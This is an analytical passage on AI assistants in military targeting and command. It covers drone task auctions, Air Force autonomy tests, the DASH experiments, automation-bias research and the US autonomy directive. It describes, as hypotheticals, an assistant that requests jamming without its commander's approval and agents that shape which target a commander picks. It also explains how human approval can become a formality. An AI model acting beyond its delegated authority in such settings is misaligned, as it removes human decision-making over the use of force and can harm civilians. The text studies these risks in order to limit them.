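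Conflicting orders can do more harm than a second visit to a target, which wastes only fuel. Suppose the command post tells the jamming aircraft at 10:02 to stay silent. The aircraft commander doesn't receive this order and tells the aircraft at 10:03 to transmit. The asynchronous auction uses timestamps to discard old bids, but if the newest order always won, the jammer would start against the command post's wishes. If the most senior order always won, the aircraft could be left following an instruction that no longer fits the situation. The sender therefore needs to state whose authority an order rests on and which earlier order it replaces. If the aircraft receives a new order that doesn't mention the 10:02 order, its software can detect that the sender may not know about the earlier one.

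A bad track is harder to deal with because all the platforms may share it. Choi and colleagues show that their algorithm avoids duplicate assignments even when aircraft have different pictures of the situation, but it doesn't correct those pictures. If a false radar appears on every map, the auction will still assign one aircraft to jam it.

Repetition can also make a bad track look more reliable. Suppose one aircraft's camera software reports a missile launcher, and such a report is four times as likely when a launcher is present as when none is. If the odds were even beforehand, the report raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Two other aircraft then relay the report, and the command post's software counts each copy as a separate observation. The odds rise to 16 to 1 and then to 64 to 1, or about 98%, though all three reports come from one camera's observation. Engineers call this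 data incest. The remedy is to label every report with the original sensor and the time of observation, and to count each observation once.

The same precaution matters for the revised US targeting doctrine, under which AI would compare data from several platforms to corroborate it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Agreement between platforms is evidence only if they observed the target separately. Withdrawing a bad track is harder than sending it, because the correction has to reach every unit that received the original, including any whose link has since failed. A track that expires unless a new observation renews it will eventually disappear even if the correction never arrives.

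### Different software on different aircraft

Aircraft from different companies can share tasks only if their software can exchange data. DARPA's earlier CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) tried to use software to make existing uncrewed aircraft work as a team. In 2019, at the Army's Yuma range in Arizona, up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones took objectives from a human commander, divided them up, and continued when communications were degraded. The US Navy then took over the software.

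The current approach is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of government-owned standard interfaces. It is meant to let the Air Force install one company's mission autonomy software on another company's aircraft and replace that software without replacing the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* names the first two pairings: Collins Aerospace's software on the General Atomics YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44A.

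Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter procurement, told the AFA panel that the software is divided into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft from crashing and handles take-off and waypoints, so it falls under airworthiness rules. Mission autonomy chooses the tactics but can do only what flight autonomy permits, an arrangement that resembles runtime assurance. Engineers can therefore change the mission software quickly, and Helfrich wants them to be able to do it overnight or between flights.

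Both pairings of aircraft and software flew in February 2026. Taylor describes the YFQ-42A flight in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, drawing on a General Atomics statement. Someone at a ground console switched on the autonomy mode, and an operator sent mission-level commands to the aircraft, which flew for more than four hours. A-GRA carried the data between Collins's software and the aircraft's systems. Shield AI stated that its Hivemind software handled changes to the mission during the YFQ-44A's flight over the Mojave Desert (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*).

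The Air Force concludes that it can separate mission software from particular aircraft. The two flights only partly support this, because each company's software flew on one type of aircraft. Swapping the software between the aircraft would be a stronger test. The Air Force plans to use software more widely. OODA Loop's *US Air Force deploys Hivemind software to enable autonomous multi-aircraft combat* reports a production contract for Hivemind that covers several designs of uncrewed jet.

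Exchanging data is also easier than agreeing on what the numbers mean. In the auction above, suppose B's software came from a company that scores everything twice as high. B would bid 14 for jamming and win it, even though neither the aircraft nor the radar had changed. This happens to give the best assignment, but if A's software had the inflated scores instead, B would never win a task that A also wanted. Companies whose software bids in the same auction would have to agree on a scoring scale as well as a message format.

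A flight on 26 October 2026 involved several aircraft. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had enabled Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly in formation and use tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* states that this test was separate from the one in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, although Shield AI announced them together.

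The claim comes from Shield AI, which did not disclose the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. It is also unclear from the accounts how the aircraft divided the work. They may have divided tasks among themselves in flight, followed a leader, or carried out roles that engineers assigned before take-off. All three would look much the same to an observer, but only the first would show that the software can share out tasks when the situation changes.

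In 2024 Shield AI flew two uncrewed Firejets that coordinated their manoeuvres with onboard computers. Its president said the test could have used 32 aircraft, but its budget and aims limited the number to two. The algorithms may be able to handle 32, but a group of that size has 496 possible links between aircraft, compared with one for a pair. Each link can fail or carry an outdated message, so a test with two aircraft provides little evidence of how 32 would perform.

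### The DASH experiments

In command posts, officers called battle managers match units to tasks and direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The US Air Force has tested software for them in Las Vegas in a series of tests called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers get about two weeks to develop tools alongside the officers who will use them.

MilitarySpot describes the first experiment, in which four industry teams and one Air Force team worked with US and Canadian battle managers in simulated combat. The teams' tools helped determine which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against a target or other object. AFRL's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) quotes the officer in charge as saying that machine support improved both the speed and the quality of decisions. Dayton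 Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* reports the first experiment's speed result. The second experiment was about matching platforms and weapons to targets, and the U.S. Department of War reported its results. For the third, seven teams built tools that proposed whole courses of action, which are sequences of moves by several kinds of forces. American, Canadian and British officers took part, according to the official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*.

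| Experiment in 2025 | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|
| First (June) | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Improved, with no figure given |
| Second (summer) | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, and 30 times as many options as people alone | On a par with people; 70% valid in one case |
| Third (September) | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

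The tasks in the third experiment included investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force itself evaluated the proposals and found that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the officers.

This comparison favours the machines. It sets the best of seven teams' tools against typical human performance, and the best of seven will look good partly by chance. The organisation that scored the proposals also ran the experiment, and the published accounts don't report whether the scorers knew which proposals came from software. Trained officers also produced valid options less than half of the time, which is odd. The tasks may have been unfamiliar, or the standard may have been easier for software to meet, such as including every fuel calculation. Even so, scoring bias is unlikely to explain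 all of a difference as large as 97% to 48%.

Errors also varied between experiments. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports hallucinations (made-up outputs) in the second experiment. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, told DVIDS that his team observed none in the third. However, the third experiment did not fully simulate weather. The organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield, so the results don't show how well the tools plan around a storm.

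More options do not always help. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer reading all of one tool's output in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each solution. The staff therefore has to let software rank the options, and the ranking largely determines which one they choose. If only 70% of 6,000 options were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and the quality of the ranking would matter more than the average quality of the options.

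One officer in the third experiment called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that people and machines together would outperform either alone. She may be right, but the figures from the third experiment compare machines with people, so they don't measure how good a plan is after an officer has corrected the software's draft.

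Officers also have to justify a recommendation to their superiors. Pallone told the AFA panel that her team had to remove the automation from a space system because battle managers didn't understand its answers. The battle managers could accept the automation again once they had enough experience to explain which factors it had considered.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a 2026 event in the series, in which a member of the Space Force led a crew of Air Force battle managers. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the event used a government-owned "orchestrator", which lets competing companies' applications run in one environment. The orchestrator's role in command posts is roughly the same as A-GRA's in aircraft.

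### The Pentagon's network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. An agent here is software that can carry out several steps towards a goal, such as searching for data, comparing it and passing on the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the network would give commanders faster access to information while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

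The official's statement describes what the technology does now, which is weaker than a rule about what it may do. It also covers only selecting and striking targets. An agent that moves a drone's camera, merges two tracks or puts five targets at the top of a list of a hundred has not selected a target in the official's sense, but it has influenced which one the commander is likely to choose. When agents pass work to one another, several of these influences can add up before a person sees the result.

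### Who is in command of a request?

Helfrich told the AFA panel that a human will decide whether to use lethal force, and called this a red line. He also compared the pilot of a crewed fighter directing four uncrewed jets to a coach calling plays. It is clear which human decides when all four jets belong to that pilot, but less clear when an assistant on one platform requests support from a platform that belongs to someone else.

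Suppose the scout helicopter's assistant asks another unit's aircraft to jam the radar. The other crew assumes that the helicopter's commander has approved the request, but the commander may not know that the assistant sent it. If the other crew works under management by exception and doesn't object in time, the jammer starts although no human has decided to use it, even though each unit has followed its own rules.

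To prevent this, a request should state which human approved it, if any, and the receiving assistant should treat it as a proposal to its own crew, so that approval in one unit doesn't count as approval in another. Human staffs already work this way. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a June exercise in which air battle managers prepared information for space and cyber operations but had no authority to carry them out. An assistant could work under the same restriction, preparing a complete request that only the owner of the jammer can approve.

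Transferring control of an aircraft can also create confusion about who is in control. If the helicopter's commander offers the camera aircraft to a transport crew and the crew's acceptance gets lost, both may believe they are in control. Confirming the acceptance doesn't solve this, because the confirmation can get lost too, and no number of further messages makes both sides certain. A practical solution is for the aircraft to record its current controller and accept orders only from that controller. The commander then finds out about the change when the aircraft rejects an order. If the new controller's link then fails, the aircraft's lost-link rules apply.

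Control of the flight should also be separate from other permissions. The command post may have allowed the helicopter's commander to jam but might not allow the transport crew to. Permission to jam or shoot should therefore lapse at the hand-over and return only if the command post renews it.

Flight tests have shown that control can pass between platforms, but they have hardly explored these difficulties. Airbus's helicopter took control of a drone in 2018, and the F-22 pilot gave orders to an aircraft that a ground unit had launched. In the Navy's test, the jets took tasks from the simulated F/A-18 while flying beyond their remote-control operator's sight. In the published accounts, the orders arrived and the aircraft followed them. A harder test would cut the link halfway through a hand-over, while both crews wanted the aircraft.

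## What happens to human judgement as the assistant does more?

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to approve, veto or correct what software proposes. Their value depends on how many of the software's mistakes that person catches. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets 10 through and one who catches 10% lets 45 through, but in both cases the unit can truthfully report that a human approved every action.

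### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequate checking, or to miss what it omits for the same reason. Suppose the assistant in the scout helicopter labels a fuel tanker as a missile launcher. The camera picture on the next screen shows a tanker, but the aircraft commander accepts the label without looking. Researchers call this an error of commission. An error of omission occurs if the assistant fails to mark a real launcher and the commander doesn't search for one because no alert has sounded.

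Loss of awareness affects people who only monitor. Here the commander looks at the picture but hasn't followed the search for the past ten minutes, and so doesn't know that the camera was filming through smoke or that a transport crew reported a tanker on that road. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the commander approves in good faith.

Loss of skill takes longer. After a year of accepting the assistant's labels, the commander may no longer be able to tell a tanker from a launcher, even with a clear picture and plenty of time.

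An order to check more carefully might reduce automation bias, but it won't tell the commander what happened during the missing ten minutes or restore lost skills.

A more reliable assistant can make all of this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A commander whose assistant is wrong once in 20 times gets regular practice at catching its errors, but if it is wrong once in 2,000 times, its first mistake may come after months of correct labels.

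### Better routine work, worse recovery

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments in fields such as process control and aviation. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task or took over a later stage, such as deciding instead of only analysing.

The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment twice, by degree of automation and by how well people did with them. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

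| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increases, routine work therefore tends to improve, but recovery from a failure tends to get worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The results for workload and awareness are weaker. Of the 11 experiments, five found that awareness fell, four found no difference, and two found that it improved.

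The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared software that only analyses information with software that also helps choose the action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. The boundary between the two kinds of software falls roughly between alerting and proposing on the ladder of initiative. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is better evidence that this boundary matters than of how much it matters.

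*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports similar evidence from an experiment on weapon release that compared manual control with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Both automated versions reduced the pilots' tracking error, but pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. Keeping control of the release decision seems to have kept them more alert.

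Jamieson and Skraaning object to using experiments like these to predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and have emergent behaviour that nobody can deduce from a laboratory task. This is a good reason not to assume that the effect would be the same size (a tau of −0.34) in a command post, but a weaker reason to ignore its direction, which also appeared in Onnasch and colleagues' few experiments with experts.

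The meta-analysis provides the least evidence about loss of skill. Most participants were students who had only just learned the task, so they had little skill to lose. If they struggled after a failure, it was more likely because they had lost track of the situation. Finding out whether a battle manager's judgement decays over several years of working with an assistant would take a study of that length.

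### Do people follow wrong advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own.

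People who knew least about AI changed their answer after receiving its advice in about 20% of cases, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If they are right, officers who take a one-day course on AI could be more likely to trust it uncritically than officers with no training.

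However, the study measured how often people switched, which includes good decisions to switch to a correct answer. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the rise at low levels of knowledge is better supported than the fall at high levels.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to get the answer right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

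These percentages understate how common automation bias was because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. This is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would have scored 50%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but can't account for the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT was released. The cadets were also not serving officers, and they were not under fire during the task.

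The cadets were also better than the public at adjusting their trust to how much testing the adviser had supposedly undergone. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the testing had been extensive and in 4.6% when it was still under way. For the public the difference was negligible (11.7% and 11.4%).

The study also reports a high rate of the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues meant to include only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes about 519 trials with advice of any kind, and the table has 516. The table therefore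 seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would be counted as showing algorithm aversion.

The design also protected people's judgement by having everyone answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees the machine's label first may follow it more often.

### Patriot and Vincennes

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They write that an error in an automated decision aid set off a chain of human and machine failures, and that the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for the accidents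 to happen.

Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, put more emphasis on the crews' role. They report that excess trust turned Patriot into a fully autonomous weapon in practice. They call it a human-in-the-loop system, but they also link the accidents to its automatic mode, which puts the crew on the loop. A crew in the loop would have approved a wrong target, while a crew on the loop would have failed to stop an engagement already under way. Stopping an engagement within a few seconds is harder than withholding approval.

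"Excess trust" is also only a partial explanation for such accidents. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an analysis that identified other problems, including too little time, poor awareness of the situation, inadequate training and the pressure of combat. A crew with no time and no independent information has little choice but to trust the screen. If its superiors also made the automated settings standard, it was mostly they who decided to rely on the machine. Hayhurst and colleagues add that the Army still judges the readiness of Patriot units by how equipment is maintained and replaced, which doesn't measure whether a crew can spot a false track.

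Rejecting correct advice from software can also be fatal. In 1988 the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Telling crews to distrust their software might have saved the aircraft in 2003, but it would have made the 1988 disaster more likely. Crews need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and trusting the software more or less in general doesn't give them that ability.

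### The dispute over speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI and military targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Pentagon maintains that human judgement stays at the centre of every targeting decision. The witnesses and the Pentagon can both be right if a human judges every target but has too little time or information to do it well.

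Kahn and colleagues report that a 20-person team in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 people. Maven combines data and uses computer vision to identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

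If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each target gets about a hundredth of the human attention. Much of the lost attention probably went into copying data between systems and doesn't need replacing, but some of the people copying data may also have noticed when something didn't fit. If the 20 work ten-hour shifts, they have 200 hours a day between them, which is two hours per target for 100 targets a day and 12 minutes for 1,000. The number of targets, which commanders decide, is therefore a bigger problem for judgement than speed.

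Some mistakes take longer to check for than others. An officer can confirm in seconds that a picture shows the building in the target file, but finding out whether the building is still a barracks requires newer information than the file contains.

The attack that has dominated the debate took place on 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, when a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Mehr News' *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* puts the deaths at more than 170, most of them schoolgirls. Mehr is an Iranian agency, so the number needs independent confirmation.

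AI's role in the strike is only alleged. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Gulf News notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish this. Mehr News quoted another senator who saw no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting, though she wanted confirmation. Maven was reportedly used in the wider campaign, but that doesn't show how this target got onto the list.

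If outdated data was the cause, it could have misled officers even without AI. The allegation would then be only that the assistant moved an old error through the process faster than anyone checked it. The three senators also cited a report that an operation was aborted after US Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that may have contained an AI hallucination. They asked the inspectors general, internal watchdogs, to investigate both cases.

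*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most useful answer would be the share of the software's mistakes that the approving officers catch. A force could measure this by planting known false targets among the real ones in exercises, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

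### When automation improves judgement

A tired or frightened crew often judges poorly, as the *Vincennes* case suggests, so an assistant can reduce errors even if it makes an officer complacent. Suppose an unaided officer misidentifies 10 vehicles in 100. An assistant misidentifies 5, and the officer, who has become complacent, catches only one of those. Errors still fall from 10 to 4.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people manage simulated uncrewed vehicles with and without software recommendations. They decided faster and more accurately with the recommendations. In the DASH experiments, the best software produced valid plans twice as often as officers did.

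Automation can also help human judgement by taking over other tasks, as the autopilot did for the pilots searching for targets in Dixon, Wickens and Chang's experiment. This is probably the safest way for an assistant to improve judgement, because the person still looks at the evidence and makes the decision.

But the benefit depends on where the freed attention goes. If the aircraft commander spends it on the camera picture, identification improves. If the command post notices that the commander is coping well and assigns a fourth aircraft, that aircraft takes up the freed attention, and the commander depends on the assistant more than before. The same software can therefore improve judgement in one unit and weaken it in another.

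A lower average error rate can also hide a change in the kind of errors made. Ten officers make different mistakes, but ten copies of one program may all mistake the same unfamiliar type of tanker for a launcher, at every crossing on the same afternoon.

### Does it help to explain the advice?

The remedy that researchers have tested most is transparency, which means showing operators the basis for the software's advice. The usual framework is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model by Chen and colleagues. It has three levels, illustrated here with an assistant that proposes sending the camera aircraft around the north side of the ridge:

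1. What the agent is doing. It shows its goal and the proposed action, in this case identifying the radar by flying the northern route.
2. Why. It shows its reasoning, for instance that the southern route has less cover and uses more fuel.
3. What it expects. It predicts a usable picture in four minutes, with a one in three chance that the ridge will block the data link.

A commander who knows that the southern route has cover that isn't on the map can reject the advice at level 2, but would have no reason to at level 1.

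*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) tested this with people directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three missions out of eight, outside information such as the commander's intent made its recommendation wrong. Participants performed better at higher levels of transparency, without a rise in workload or response time.

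Later experiments mostly agree. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, higher transparency made people more accurate and faster, and they reported a lower workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises the wider research, in which transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and in most studies doesn't slow them down. But some studies found no benefit, and in at least one, people became less accurate because the explanations made them more inclined to agree with the advice even when it was wrong.

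Gegoff and colleagues found that extra information improved participants' decisions only when the software also made a recommendation. They had predicted that it would help most without one, since people would then need it more. Participants did scrutinise the information more closely when there was no recommendation. The information is perhaps easier to use when there is a definite proposal to test it against.

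Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much explanation they saw made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. In the first experiment, 73 students each chose between two vehicles in 150 missions.

In most of this research, participants sit at a screen and pick the better vehicle or plan. The software is wrong far more often than any armed force would accept, because researchers need enough mistakes to measure. Participants learn to expect errors and read the explanations to find them. An officer who has seen only correct advice for months may not read the explanations at all.

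### Confidence displays, checks, training and limits

A display could show how confident the software is in each recommendation, so that people know when to be careful. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants used the confidence information but were no more accurate overall. When confidence was low, they took longer, reported a higher workload, and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also accepted less of the right advice.

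In an invented example of how that can happen, the advice is right in 75 of 100 missions and wrong in 25. An operator who accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice makes 67.5 + 10 = 77.5 correct decisions. A more cautious operator, who accepts 85% and rejects 55%, makes 63.75 + 13.75 = 77.5. The cautious operator accepts less wrong advice but rejects more right advice, so the total number of errors stays the same. Explanations can reduce the total, because an operator who understands the reasoning behind the advice can make fewer errors of both kinds.

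For weapons, though, the trade-off may be worthwhile. The cautious operator follows wrong advice 3.75 fewer times and rejects right advice 3.75 more times. If following wrong advice means bombing a school and a rejected correct target can wait until tomorrow, most people would want the display, even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

Telling people to check harder has a poor record. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received feedback whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and examine the display carefully, but it made them no more accurate. Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's seems more promising, because they then have to look at the evidence. The cadets worked this way, and the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a delayed cue did less harm than an instant one, is consistent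 with the idea. Neither study isolated the effect. The extra step also takes time that a crew under missile attack doesn't have, so it is better suited to reviewing a target list than to releasing flares.

Training on failures means letting people experience the software's mistakes before they depend on it. There is evidence that this changes how people use automation, and it might make the lumberjack effect smaller. Onnasch and colleagues found that none of their 18 experiments had included such training, so their results describe operators who met their first failure unprepared. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, though the cadets had general education about AI and not practice with this adviser's errors. People would also need retraining after software updates, because an updated assistant may fail in new ways.

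Workload limits have the least direct evidence, although the case for them is strong. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when the pictures were more heavily obscured and they had less time. The increase may reflect sensible doubt about their own answers as much as pressure. The stronger argument for limits is that no officer could read the thousands of solutions an hour that some DASH tools produced. A limit could cap the number of approvals per officer per hour, with further requests going to a second officer or waiting. Adaptive automation could instead take over some of the officer's other tasks. During an attack, however, a queue also delays urgent requests, so commanders will want to lift the limit just when officers are most likely to approve a mistake.

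## What do laws and military rules let an assistant start on its own?

Neither the law of armed conflict nor US policy sets a maximum number of strikes that one officer may approve in an hour. A force that wants such a limit must write its own. Existing rules mostly concern the use of force. They leave an assistant largely free to rearrange a display, move a camera or propose a target, and become strict only where software could choose what to attack.

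The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Because it is a policy rather than a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. It applies to weapon systems that use "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force", and non-kinetic force would include radio energy. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, systems that aren't weapons, or cyber capabilities. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already cover cyber systems.

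### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

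These definitions separate management by consent from management by exception. A missile aircraft that attacks only the vehicles its commander has picked is semi-autonomous. It counts as autonomous if it picks a vehicle itself and gives the commander ten seconds to object, even though a human is on the loop the whole time.

An operator may also select a particular group of targets, such as a formation of enemy tanks on a certain road, but not a general type, such as a model of tank. An aircraft ordered to "destroy those four launchers" is therefore semi-autonomous. The same aircraft becomes autonomous if the order is "destroy any launcher you find in the valley in the next ten minutes", even though an officer approved the area and the time. Acting within a pre-approved area, one of the four lost-link behaviours described earlier, therefore matters much more for an aircraft carrying missiles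 than for one carrying only a camera. The missile aircraft counts as autonomous if its designers intended it to have such a mode, even if it never uses it.

For some weapons, the classification depends on how crews use them. The directive counts a homing missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the target the operator selected. The missile can't detect whether the crew has applied those tactics properly. A missile that hits the selected ship when it is alone may hit something else in a crowded strait.

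### Jamming, decoys, cues and target lists

The directive explicitly allows a semi-autonomous weapon, on its own initiative, to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and choose when to fire. The operator must still decide which targets to engage. An assistant in an armed aircraft could therefore point out a launcher, wait for the commander to select it, and then choose when to fire the missile.

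The directive mentions jamming and decoys only as things that might make a weapon fail, so how it applies to an assistant's use of them has to be inferred. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it probably doesn't cover a jammer on an aircraft without weapons. If the Pentagon treats jamming as non-kinetic force, the directive does apply, but it exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a radar, from its strictest review. Either way, an assistant could start the jammer without top Pentagon officials having approved the design. In the scout group, the assistant may not do so because the command post hasn't delegated the decision. The directive is even less of an obstacle to using a decoy that only imitates an aircraft.

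Target nomination is harder to classify under the directive, which defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". Software that ranks a list of vehicles has identified them, but an officer still has to choose one for engagement, so formally the officer selects the target. The directive also may not cover software that runs in a command post and isn't part of a weapon.

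| What software starts | Does it use force? | Likely place under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new map page, or a proposed route | No | Outside | No |
| Turning an unarmed aircraft's camera towards a vehicle | No | Outside | No |
| Cueing a possible target to an armed aircraft's crew | No | Semi-autonomous, if the operator selects the target | No |
| Nominating targets to a command post | No, but it influences where others use force | Outside, unless the software is part of a weapon system | No |
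| Launching an unarmed decoy | No | Outside | No |
| Jamming a radar | Arguably, and without physical destruction | Outside, or inside but exempt | No |
| Shooting down a missile aimed at a crewed ship, with an operator able to stop it | Yes | Operator-supervised autonomous, exempt | No |
| Choosing and attacking a vehicle in the valley | Yes | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The table shows how far an assistant can influence an attack before the strictest rule applies. It is based on one interpretation of the 2023 text, and the Pentagon might classify a particular system differently.

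### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack, so an officer can exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding to activate the weapon and setting where and when it may operate. Campaigners for tighter rules want "meaningful human control" instead. This standard is intended to be stricter, but it also needs a definition before engineers can design a weapon to meet it.

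The directive's practical requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. Its interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, much as McDaniel's rules for fighter cockpits required. Developers must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and again after changes.

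Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval twice. Before formal development, it comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Four groups of systems don't need this review:

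- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets.
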